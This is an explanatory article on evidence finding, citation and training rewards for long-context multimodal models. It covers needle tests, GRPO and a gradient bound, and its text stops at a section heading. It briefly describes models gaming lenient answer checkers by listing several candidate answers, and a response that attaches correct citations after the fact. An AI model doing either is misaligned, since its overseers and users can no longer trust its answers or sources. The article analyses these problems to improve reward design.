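# Checking evidence and citations in long-context multimodal models: the tasks and the rewards

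## Long inputs, evidence and training rewards: the background

A long-context multimodal model is a neural network that takes a very long input of text, page images, photographs, video frames or audio and answers in text. People use these models to ask questions about material that is too long to go through by hand, such as annual reports, scanned files or recordings of meetings. The answer is usually in a few of those pages or minutes, and users need to know which ones if they want to rely on it.

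Developers shape this ability partly through rewards, which are scores that a program gives the model's attempts during training. The simplest is the final-answer reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. A reward can also depend on whether the model found the right evidence, whether its citations support its claims, whether it left out misleading material and how it handled sources that disagree.

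### An invented case

In this invented example, a model receives 80 items: a 60-page report (P1 to P60), 10 photographs (I1 to I10) and a 50-minute video of a meeting, split into ten five-minute segments (V1 to V10). The question is how many pumps were in service at a plant at the end of 2024. A table row on P37 lists 12 installed pumps. In V7, from 31:10 to 31:40 in the video, an engineer says that the crew took two out in November and did not return them, so the answer is 10.

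Gold evidence is the set of passages, pages, image regions or video segments that the maker of a task has marked as necessary for the answer. Here it consists of P37 and V7. P37 alone gives 12, and V7 alone shows two missing pumps but no total. A distractor is material that looks relevant but does not support the correct answer. One distractor is I4, a photograph of 12 pumps at another plant, which appears to support the wrong answer of 12. Another is P12, which gives 10 pumps in service, but for 2023. A model that reads the wrong year therefore still answers correctly, and checking only its answer will not reveal the mistake.

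### Pages, video and sound as tokens

Before a model processes an input, software splits it into tokens, small units that the model handles one by one. For text, Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token to about four characters, and 100 tokens to about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle. Text shares this window with other media, and *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives a range of hundreds to millions of tokens for a detailed image, a multi-image document or a long video.

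An image costs tokens by area. Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide for its Claude models, counts one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels:

$$\text{tokens} = \lceil \text{width}/28 \rceil \times \lceil \text{height}/28 \rceil$$

An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels therefore uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. The limit per image is 4,784 tokens on Claude 4.7 and later models and 1,568 on the others, and the system shrinks any image that exceeds it. Under the lower limit, the system shrinks an image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 1,456 by 819, which can make small print illegible before the model processes it. Other companies count differently. For example, OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* treats a 1,024-by-1,024 image as 32 × 32 patches and multiplies by 1.2 to get 1,229 tokens.

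A model may receive a PDF page as an image, as text, or as both. Gemini models treat PDF pages as images, according to Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models*. Anthropic sends the page image together with the extracted text, and the text alone typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page.

Software samples still frames from video. Gemini models take one frame a second by default, and Google warns that this rate can miss details in fast motion. Google's *Media resolution* lists the default token rates for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. These allow an estimate for the pump case, assuming that a video's soundtrack uses as many tokens as separate audio.

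| Part of the input | Units | Tokens per unit | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 60 pages | 560 | 33,600 |
| Photographs | 10 images | 1,120 | 11,200 |
| Video, picture | 3,000 frames | 70 | 210,000 |
| Video, sound | 3,000 seconds | 25 | 75,000 |
| Total | | | 329,800 |

The video takes up 86% of the total. The table page and the engineer's half minute together come to 3,410 tokens, about 1%. The estimate is rough because Google's guides give different figures. Its token-counting guide gives 263 tokens per second of video, which would bring the meeting alone to 789,000 tokens. Resolution matters as much. A frame at 70 tokens gets an eighth as many as a report page, and Google recommends 280 per frame for video with dense text, which would bring the pump case to about 960,000 tokens.

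Some systems process fewer tokens by loading only part of the input. Several of Google's Flash models have an "agentic" mode in which the model moves along a video's timeline and loads only the transcript, frames or sound it needs to answer the question. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens. The model therefore does part of its search for evidence before the content enters its context window. Other systems don't accept every medium. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as having a million-token window and accepting only text and images. The pump case would fit in that window, but the engineer's spoken remark would reach the model only through a transcript.

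### What a context length leaves open

A model can accept a long input without using all of it well. R&D World, a trade magazine, cited Google's own evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. On MRCR v2, a test of retrieval from long text, the model scored 77% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at a million, a length that its context window nominally covered.

The best models have since closed much of that gap. OpenAI's eight-needle test requires a model to find planted passages. According to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% from there to a million. The length ranges differ, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable, but the best models can clearly now retrieve planted text. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that the field still lacks stable, widely accepted measures of realistic use, and names relevance filtering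 and contradictions among the things to measure.

The kind of text around the evidence can matter more than the amount. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence giving a "secret code" for a common noun, such as "river", in a longer text and varied only the filler. When the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was other secret-code sentences, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. However, at those lengths every text with this filler also contained sentences that gave the same noun a different code. As Liu describes the task, nothing marks one of the codes as the true one, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. In shorter texts without such contradictions, five small models scored 0.97 to 1.00.

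Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, avoided that ambiguity. They took 270 questions about long PDFs, checked that only the source document answered each one, and placed the source among other documents, which were either look-alikes on the same topic or random documents of similar length. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini answered 76.3% of the questions correctly from the source alone, 74.8% with four random documents added and 70.7% with four look-alikes. Pooled over two context sizes, the difference between look-alikes and random documents is statistically significant (p = 0.016) but small, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with four look-alikes than with four random documents. They ran these comparisons on extracted text only, because a source plus its distractors exceeded the limits for page images. Their figures therefore do not measure how much a look-alike such as P12 lowers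 accuracy when it is supplied as page images.

### Verifiable rewards and one step of GRPO

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token over a vast body of data, comes first. The training after it, post-training, consists mostly of two kinds of work. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning it generates answers of its own, and a reward determines which of them become more likely. When a program can compute that reward by a fixed check, such as a comparison with a reference answer or a run of software tests, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, write its objective for a context $X$ and a question $Q$ as

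$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Q)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid X,Q)}\,[\,r_{\text{ans}}(y)\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training examples, $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over answers $y$, and $\theta$ are its adjustable parameters. Training changes $\theta$ to raise the average reward. In the pump case, $r_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer is 10 and 0 otherwise.

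Chen and colleagues pursue this objective with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from Shao and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and sample eight responses for each prompt. GRPO scores each response against the others for the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Suppose the model answers the pump question eight times, and two responses end in 10, which is correct, while six end in 12. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$, so the eight advantages sum to zero. (Code that divides by $n-1$ in the standard deviation gives 1.62 and −0.54.) The update then pushes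 up the probability of every token in the correct responses and pushes down that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far from its old value in one update. If all eight responses had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero, and the reward would contribute nothing to the update from that prompt.

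Every token in a response receives the same advantage. Suppose one of the two correct responses combined P37 with V7 and the other took its 10 from P12. Both receive 1.73, so the update reinforces the misread year in the second as strongly as the correct subtraction in the first. One of the six wrong responses may have found P37 and missed only the engineer's remark, but all its tokens receive −0.58, including those that quote the table correctly. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect in training on long texts. With a reward for the final answer alone, the share of gold passages that the model identified soon stopped rising, which they attribute to a learning signal that nearly vanishes for individual passages.

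### Four questions about one response

To reward anything beyond the answer, a trainer needs the model to show its sources. A citation is a pointer from a claim in the response to an item in the input. *MMLongCite* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a test of citation in long multimodal inputs, numbers each image, frame or text passage, and the model has to put the relevant numbers after its statements. A program can compare those numbers with a list of gold evidence. It can't as easily decide whether half a minute of speech establishes a claim, so trainers use a verifier, a separate model that judges support or scores likelihoods when the program computes the reward. Any errors the verifier makes become part of the reward.

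With citations in hand, four questions about a response come apart:

- Is the answer right?
- Did the model find the gold evidence?
- Do the citations support the claims, each citation taken by itself?
- Did the cited evidence cause the answer, so that different evidence would have produced a different answer?

Four invented responses to the pump question show how they diverge.

| Response | Answer right | Gold evidence found | Citations support claims | Cited evidence caused answer |
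|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "12 installed (P37), two taken out (V7), so 10." The model worked from both. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: "10 in service at the end of 2024 (P12)." | yes | no | no | yes |
| C: "12 in service at the end of 2024 (P37)." | no | half | no | yes |
| D: The same words as A, but the model took 10 from P12 and attached P37 and V7 afterwards. | yes | yes | yes | no |

A final-answer reward gives A, B and D the same score. Response B shows why the fourth question needs care, because its citation correctly identifies where the 10 came from, but that source is the wrong one. Response D's text is identical to A's, so neither a person nor a verifier can tell them apart by reading it. Distinguishing them requires changing the input and running the model again. If the table on P37 showed 14 instead of 12, the model behind A should answer 12, while the model behind D would still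 answer 10.

A model's measured scores on the first and third questions can also differ. Zhou and colleagues scored 28 models from 0 to 100 on answer correctness and on citations, using a combined measure of precision and recall for the citations. On the video tasks, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro scored 82.9 for answers and 54.6 for citations, while Google's small Gemma-4-E4B scored 45.5 for answers and 65.0 for citations. The comparison omits Claude and GPT models because their interfaces accepted too few images per request for the test (100 and 50, by Zhou and colleagues' count). Anthropic now accepts up to 600, except on models with a 200,000-token window.

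None of these scores directly measures what caused an answer, which may not have come from the input. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a document conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model often follows its training. In the pump case, the model could not have learned the figure in training because the plant is invented. But if the question were about a well-known company's accounts, a model could recall the figure from training, then find the page that states it and cite that page correctly.

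## What needle-in-a-haystack tasks test

A needle-in-a-haystack test measures whether a model can find one known fact in a long input. A tester writes a short statement (the needle), inserts it at a chosen depth in long filler (the haystack) and asks the model for it. Depth runs from 0% at the start of the input to 100% at the end. Repeating the test at many input lengths and depths gives a grid of scores. Because the tester knows where the needle is, every question comes with its gold evidence marked, which makes the format attractive for training as well as testing.

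Greg Kamradt, a software developer, ran the original text version in 2023. His needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He hid it in a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham and asked models what the best thing to do in San Francisco is. The question repeats the needle's words, and little else in the essays resembles the needle, so a model can pass by matching words.

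### Harder text versions

RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia released in 2024, has 13 tasks in four groups. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to find labeled numbers hidden in a long text. Some of these tasks add needles with other labels as distractors, some give one label several numbers and require all of them, and some require the numbers for several labels at once. In the tracing task, the text assigns a value to one variable, sets a second variable equal to the first, and so on, and the model has to list every variable with that value. In the aggregation tasks, the model has to find the most frequent words in a long list, which it can't do from any single passage. The last group takes ordinary reading questions and surrounds the relevant paragraph with irrelevant ones. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models with claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, and only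 about half performed satisfactorily at 32,000.

NoLiMa, by Modarressi and colleagues (2025), removes the words that the question and the needle share. The needle might be a sentence about Yuki living next to the Semper Opera House, while the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model needs background knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden to recognise the needle. GPT-4o, now an old model, was among the best of the 13 models tested, but its score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on OpenAI's eight-needle test are a better guide to what current models can retrieve, but that test does not remove word overlap as NoLiMa does.

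### Needles in images and documents

Weiyun Wang and colleagues extended the test to mixed text and images in 2024 with MM-NIAH, whose haystacks are web pages that interleave the two. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two kinds of needle. A text needle is a short invented fact, such as "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse." An image needle is a small picture pasted into one of the haystack's larger images, and the model has to choose the matching picture from several options.

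Visual Haystacks, by Tsung-Han Wu and colleagues (2024), uses only photographs, up to 10,000 of them. A typical question is whether the photograph with a truck also contains a dog, so the model has to find the truck first. Guessing yes or no gives a baseline of 50% on these questions.

*Document Haystack* (Huybrechts, Ronanki and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 annual reports by US companies, each cut to eight lengths from 5 to 200 pages. Every version was made twice, which gives 400 documents. One set has needles such as "The secret sport is 'basketball'" printed on the pages in varied fonts, sizes and colours. In the other set, a picture of a basketball replaces the word. Documents of 25 pages or more contain 25 needles each, so when a question asks about one, the other 24 act as distractors. A program marks an answer correct if it contains the right word or, for picture needles, an accepted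 synonym.

| Needle and input | Model | 5 pages | 25 pages | 50 pages | 200 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text needle, extracted text | Nova Lite | 100.0% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 89.9% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 99.5% | 97.8% | 91.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 100.0% | 97.9% | 98.4% | – |
| Text needle, page images | Nova Lite | 100.0% | 85.0% | 76.6% | 62.9% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.2% | 82.7% | 64.0% | 51.8% |
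| | GPT-4o-mini | 96.0% | 89.3% | 86.1% | – |
| Text-plus-picture needle, page images | Nova Lite | 84.0% | 61.4% | 52.2% | 37.0% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 67.4% | 56.8% | 38.7% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 43.2% | 39.4% | 26.9% | – |

The same needles in the same reports are much harder to retrieve from page images than from extracted text. At 200 pages, the difference is 27 points for Amazon's Nova Lite and 40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this comes from failing to read the needles, since Gemini missed 17% of the text needles even in five-page documents, where there is little to search. Gemini encoded each page in about 258 tokens, against 1,626 for Nova Lite, and Huybrechts and colleagues suspect that using so few tokens lost small details.

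The 5-page column is also an unfair baseline, because documents of 5 and 10 pages contain only the easier needles, such as "the secret fruit", where any picture of a fruit is probably the answer. Longer documents add labels such as "the secret animal #3", and the model has to work out which of several animals goes with that label. Comparing only documents of 25 pages or more is fairer, and Nova Lite still loses 22 points on text needles and 24 on picture needles over that range. All three models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table is better evidence about what makes a needle hard than about how well current models do.

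### Searching 46,260 files

A haystack can also be larger than any context window. *MultiHaystack* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 25,652 images, 10,419 videos and 10,189 documents, along with 747 questions that each have exactly one supporting item. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and models and people then removed those that had several valid answers or lacked a specific detail such as a place or date. Xu and colleagues also removed questions that a model could answer without the supporting item. To make the search harder, they scraped the web for items related to each question and checked by hand that none contained the answer.

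A retriever, a separate model that ranks items by similarity to the question, selects five items from this collection, and the answering model sees only those. GPT-5 answered 80.9% of the questions correctly when Xu and colleagues gave it the right item directly, but 51.4% when it was given the five items chosen by a retriever called E5-V.

| Where the evidence is | Questions | Right item in the top five | GPT-5 correct, searching all files | GPT-5 correct, searching only that kind of file |
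|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 433 | 62.8% | 43.2% | 52.7% |
| Videos | 105 | 61.0% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Documents | 209 | 75.1% | 64.1% | 70.8% |
| All | 747 | 66.0% | 51.4% | 59.8% |

Missed retrieval accounts for most of the drop. If GPT-5 answered 80.9% of questions when the right item was among the five retrieved and none otherwise, it would score 0.66 × 0.809, or about 53%, close to its actual score of 51.4%. On images, however, GPT-5 did far worse than the retriever's success rate would suggest. In pools of the same total size, a retriever also found fewer of the right items when images, videos and documents were mixed than when all the items were of one kind. One recurring error was returning a striking image when the evidence was in a video.

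These results measure a retriever and a reader together, so they do not show how well GPT-5 searches its own context window. The video scores also call for caution because GPT-4o wrote the questions from eight evenly spaced frames, and the retriever also receives eight frames per video. In the 50-minute meeting of the pump case, eight frames would be about six minutes apart. They could easily miss the engineer's half minute in V7, and they would contain none of the speech.

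### Needles in long video

The simplest video version inserts a conspicuous frame into a long recording. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that a 235-billion-parameter model, given one frame per second, correctly answered all questions on videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% of those on videos of about two hours, or a million tokens. *VideoChat-Flash* (2025) had already objected that many models scored above 99% on this kind of test, so the results did not distinguish between them.

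Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *NeMo* that such needles are too easy because they are unrelated to the surrounding video. They instead built montages from short clips of one television programme, so that the needle and its distractors share a style and often a setting. The needles last 3.3 seconds on average, and the model has to give the start and end of each. An answer counts if its overlap with the true interval is at least 70% of the total time the two cover. If the needle were the engineer's remark at 31:10 to 31:40, an answer of 31:15 to 31:45 would pass, because the two overlap for 25 of the 35 seconds they cover, or 71%.

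| | Under 2.5 minutes | 2.5 to 15 minutes | Over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.0% | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.3% | 56.9% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.7% | 11.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-4o's collapse is partly due to how few frames it saw. Hu and colleagues gave it at most 160 frames, and the long montages average nearly 30 minutes, so it saw about one frame every 11 seconds and many three-second needles fell between frames. The Gemini models received up to 3,600 frames. The format of the prompt also mattered, since writing the time beside each frame raised GPT-4o's score from 31.6% to 64.1% on short montages with object needles. These are again old models, and their scores partly reflect how many frames each could accept at the time.

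*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports a test that separates missing the needle from misreading it. The needle is an image containing text that replaces one frame of a long video, and the score counts only needles whose questions the model can answer when it sees the image alone. InternVL3.5-2B, a small model, was given 144 evenly spaced frames regardless of the video's length. Its accuracy fell by about 17 points as the video grew from 144 to 2,025 frames, because the sample included the needle less often. With only about 33 needles at each length, one needle moves the score by three points, but the 17-point drop is too large to dismiss as noise.

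Sound needs a separate test because a model can see every frame and still miss what someone says. In *AVOC*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) hid a random six-digit number in videos of up to an hour, either as a caption on a single frame or as a synthetic voice spliced into the soundtrack, and accepted only exact matches. OmniZip, an earlier system that uses the audio to help discard video tokens, deteriorated beyond about 2,000 seconds on captions and 3,000 seconds on speech. Their own system, AVOC, also discards most tokens but chooses which to keep partly by relevance to the question. It lost accuracy only at isolated points beyond 3,000 seconds, though an independent test would be more convincing. Of all these designs, the spoken needle is the closest to the remark in V7.

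### Does the position matter?

Nelson Liu and colleagues made position effects well known with *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They placed the one passage that answers a question at different positions among up to 29 others. Models did best when that passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. In some settings, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the passage in the middle than with no passages at all.

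Later multimodal results show no common pattern in how a needle's position affects accuracy. Huybrechts and colleagues found a slight dip in the middle for Nova Lite on picture needles and none for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The dip could be chance, because each tenth of the document had only about 63 questions, which gives a standard error of six points at an accuracy near 40%. On Hu and colleagues' long montages, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58.5%, 61.4% and 60.2% for needles in the first, middle and last thirds. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 50.9%, 49.2% and 41.2%, so it was weakest at the end. Position effects seem to depend on the model and the kind of needle, and are smaller in the stronger models. Spreading needles evenly over all depths in training data is sensible, so that no position becomes a shortcut.

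### Retrieval heads

A high score does not show how a model finds the needle. One line of research looks inside, at the attention heads, which are small components in each layer that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. Wu and colleagues had found "retrieval heads" in text models by looking for heads that copy the needle into the answer word by word. This criterion does not work for a picture, which has no words to copy. Li and colleagues therefore measured how much attention flows from the question to the evidence. For an example $x$ with question tokens $q$ and evidence tokens $G_x$, the score of head $h$ is

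$$S_h(x) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\;\sum_{s\in G_x} A^h_{t\to s}$$

where $A^h_{t\to s}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from question token $t$ to input token $s$. If a head in the pump case gives on average 30% of its attention to P37 and V7, its score is 0.30. Some heads attend to certain places whatever the question is, so Li and colleagues subtract the score that the head gets when "N/A" replaces the question. If that were 0.05, the head would end up with 0.25.

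Across six models from the Qwen and Gemma families, between 4.4% and 10.2% of attention heads accounted for half of the total positive score. To test whether these heads matter, Li and colleagues set the attention weights of the top 5% (58 heads) to zero in Qwen3-VL-8B. Retrieval on MM-NIAH failed severely at every length and depth, and far less when they disabled 58 random heads instead. They had identified the top heads on inputs of 8,000 tokens, but disabling them also cut accuracy at 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, to 0% for image needles and 9.1% for text needles.

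The effect carried over to questions about real documents. Disabling the retrieval heads lowered the model's score from 48.2% to 5.7% on MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDFs, and from 71.2% to 8.9% on SlideVQA, which uses slide decks. This is the best evidence here that needle tasks test something practical tasks need. The evidence is imperfect because disabling random heads also lowered the two scores, to 32.2% and 52.6%, and disabling the top 10% often made the model repeat itself endlessly. However, when Li and colleagues blocked only the attention from the evidence to the question and answer, leaving the heads' other functions intact, retrieval still degraded substantially.

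Text and image needles rely on partly different attention heads. On average, the two sets overlapped by 51%, while the heads for plain text and for the same text rendered as an image overlapped by 79%. Most of the text heads in Qwen3-VL-8B also predate its training on images, since 46 of the 58 were already in the top 5% in its text-only predecessor. These results suggest that training on text needles might help more with scanned pages than with photographs, but Li and colleagues did not train any models to test this.

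### What a high score leaves open

Suppose a tester adds the sentence "The secret fruit is an apple" to P37 of the pump report and asks for the secret fruit. A model can answer "apple" by finding that one sentence, without understanding anything about pumps. The actual question requires the model to combine P37 with V7 and reject P12 and I4.

Finding several pieces of evidence is harder than finding one. If a model finds each piece 95% of the time, independently, it finds both of two pieces 90% of the time and all of five only 77% of the time. It can also fail to combine the pieces correctly after finding them. In the MultiHaystack experiment, GPT-5 got about a fifth of the questions wrong even when it had the right item, and Xu and colleagues describe models that matched the wrong chart values to labels or failed to connect information from different parts of a page.

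RULER's tracing task tests some of this, as does MM-NIAH, which also has counting and reasoning questions. *VideoChat-Flash* goes further by inserting into a video a chain of images, each leading to the next, with the needle at the end. But in all of these tests the planted material is treated as true, so the model never has to decide whether an engineer's recollection should override a printed table.

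Hu and colleagues found that scores on their montages correlate at 0.998 with scores on MLVU, a broader test of long-video understanding, and at 0.777 with scores on Video-MME. That makes a needle test an easy way to compare models. The correlations don't show that training a model on needles would raise its scores on the broader tests, because good models tend to do well on many tasks.

### Needle tasks as training data

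A needle task that a model nearly always solves is almost useless for GRPO, because most groups of responses get identical rewards. At a success rate of 99.5%, the chance that all eight responses in a group are correct is $0.995^8$, or 96%. At a success rate of 60%, fewer than 2% of groups are all correct or all wrong. The task has to be hard enough to produce failures, and the difficulty has to come from the search.

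Planting several needles is one way to make the task harder. On short montages with object needles, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B found 62.2% of single needles but only 27.3% when a question had several. With several needles, a model also can't succeed by returning the first plausible match, such as by stopping at P37 and answering 12.

Look-alike distractors make the model read closely. The numbered animals in *Document Haystack* serve this purpose within one file. *VideoChat-Flash* adds false chains of images beside the true one, so a model cannot skip the chain and pick whichever image looks planted. But a look-alike can become a second correct answer, as in effect happened in Liu's secret-code test, and rewarding a model on such data would reinforce lucky guesses. Hu and colleagues guard against this by excluding distractor scenes in which their software has tagged the target object.

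The question should also avoid the needle's wording, as in NoLiMa. The pump question asks about pumps "in service", while the engineer talks about taking two out. A model that searches for the question's phrase will find P12, the page with the wrong year.

Finally, the maker has to check that the question depends on the input. Random content is the simplest safeguard, because a model can't guess a random six-digit number or recall it from training. For realistic questions, the maker can run a model without the evidence and discard the questions it still answers correctly, as Xu and colleagues did. *Factorized Context Attention* does the opposite and shows the model only the needle, which reveals needles the model can't read at any context length.

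A long video does not guarantee that a question requires searching through it. *Video-Index* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 answered 81% of 300 Video-MME questions correctly from 32 frames and 85% from 600, where guessing would give 25%. On the newer Video-MME-v2, the same increase in frames raised its accuracy from 46% to 60%. Rewarding correct answers on the older set would mostly reinforce answers that a model can reach from 32 frames, with little need to search the rest of the video.

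## Why a correct final answer is too little to train on

A final-answer reward needs only a question and a reference answer, so it is the easiest reward to set up for long inputs. Researchers who want to add to it object that it gives full credit to a right answer the model reached the wrong way. They also object that it gives the model very little help in finding evidence scattered over several places.

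### Credit for the wrong route

The argument about false credit has three premises:

1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. A model can reach the right answer without the gold evidence, whether from memory, by a guess or from the wrong page.
3. A training update makes every step of an above-average response more likely, including the steps that picked the source.

It follows that training strengthens a wrong route whenever that route gives the right answer, as P12 does in the pump case.

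Training can widen a wrong route's lead over the right one. Suppose the model combines P37 and V7 5% of the time, goes to P12 20% of the time and answers 12 the remaining 75% of the time. The first two routes earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. If each route has one adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the gradient for a route's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375 for the right route and 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 for P12. Both routes become more common, but the score for P12 rises four times as much because the model already took that route four times as often. The P12 route will then give a wrong answer on a report in which the number changed between the two years.

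Guessing is the least harmful way to reach a correct answer without the right evidence. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so once the model does better than that on a question, guessing scores below average and training discourages it. An answer from memory or a misread page can be right every time on a given question, and then the reward never penalises it there. But a bad habit has to work across many questions to survive, so the training data matters as well as the reward. For example, going to the first page with matching words earns little reward if most training questions include a matching page with a wrong number.

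Some teams address this through the training data. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, in *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), dropped questions that a model could still answer without the source document. This catches answers from memory but would not catch answers from P12, because P12 is removed along with the rest of the report. Catching those would require removing only P37 and V7. *LoongRL* (2025) describes another method, KeyChain, which hides the real question behind a chain of keys scattered through the input. The model must follow the chain to find the question. That forces some reading, but a model that has found the question can still misread the year.

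The program that checks answers can also give undeserved credit. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mostly rewards the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's final answer. A model can exploit this by listing several candidate answers, so "10 or 12" would earn full credit in the pump case. The paper therefore uses another model as judge for questions that compare several people or things. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) accepts any answer that contains the reference text, so "10 or 12" would pass there too.

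There is little direct evidence of false credit during training. *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a response from an answer-only model that matches the words of the question and overlooks details in the text, but one chosen example does not establish how often this happens.

There is more evidence for the opposite error, in which correct steps are penalised because the final answer is wrong. *QwenLong-L1.5* uses ROUGE-L to measure how much the wording of right and wrong responses overlaps. The overlap was 45.4 on questions about financial reports and 27.7 on short competition mathematics. Some of that difference probably comes from quoting the same report, so it overstates how much reasoning the responses share. However, the team also tried leaving wrong responses out of the update whenever the model's output became too random. A model with four billion parameters then averaged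 59.4 on six tests, against 56.1 with ordinary GRPO, so penalising every step of a wrong response seems to make training less effective.

### Why one piece of evidence earns so little

A final-answer reward gives a weak signal when pieces of evidence are useful only in combination, as P37 and V7 are. A model that selects P37 gains nothing unless it happens to select V7 in the same response. Chen and colleagues formalise this in Proposition 1 of *LongRLVR*, which bounds how strongly a final-answer reward pushes a model to select one needed item.

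Divide the input into $N$ items. Let $z_j$ be 1 if the model selects item $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $p_j$ be the probability that it does. Each item has an adjustable score $s_j$, and raising the score makes selection more likely. The probability of selecting a particular set $Z$ is

$$\pi(Z) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j z_j + \psi(Z)\Big)$$

where $\psi$ lets the choice of one item depend on the others. Differentiating $\log \pi(Z)$ with respect to $s_j$ gives $z_j - p_j$. The standard policy-gradient identity then gives the gradient of the expected reward $r$:

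$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial s_j} = \mathbb{E}[\,r\,(z_j - p_j)\,] = \text{Cov}(r, z_j)$$

Training therefore raises the score of P37 only to the extent that reward and the selection of P37 go together. Since $z_j$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance can be written as

$$\text{Cov}(r, z_j) = p_j(1-p_j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid z_j = 0]\big)$$

The difference in parentheses is how much higher the expected reward is when the model selects the item. Chen and colleagues assume that the expected reward depends only on which gold items the model selected:

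$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid Z] = \mu_0 + f(Z \cap G)$$

Here $G$ is the gold evidence, $\mu_0$ is a baseline for answers that come out right anyway, and $f$ never falls when the model adds a gold item. The baseline cancels in the subtraction. Item $j$ can add at most some amount $\bar\delta_j$, and it adds something only if the model has also selected the other items that make it useful. With $\mathcal{E}_j$ as the name for that event, the proposition states

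$$0 \le \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial s_j} \le p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar\delta_j\,\Pr(\mathcal{E}_j)$$

The last factor is the chance that the rest of the evidence is already there, and it can be tiny.

Suppose the model in the pump case can't tell which of the 80 items are needed. It selects each item independently with probability $p = 0.025$, or two items on average, and earns a reward of 1 if it selects all the needed items and 0 otherwise. With $g$ needed items, the gradient for each one is $p^g(1-p)$.

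| Needed items | Chance of selecting them all | Gradient for one of them | Groups of eight responses with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 1 in 200 |
| 4 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 | 1 in 320,000 |

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which raises the advantage of a single success among eight responses from 0.875 to 2.65. The larger advantage helps little when only one group in 320,000 contains a success.

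Chen and colleagues call the gradients "exponentially vanishing" in their conference abstract but write of "significant vanishing gradients" in the full paper. "Exponentially" fits the independent case above, where each additional needed item multiplies the gradient by 0.025. Input length matters less than the number of needed items. If the input doubled to 160 items and the model still selected two on average, the two-item gradient would fall to about a quarter of its current value.

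The two problems also make each other worse. Suppose that selecting P12, a distractor page, always produces the answer 10. Selecting that one item is then enough to earn the final-answer reward, and the gradient for P12 is about 0.024, or 40 times the gradient for P37, so training strongly favors the wrong page. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the reward depends only on gold items and that every lucky answer is part of the baseline.

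### Where the assumptions fail

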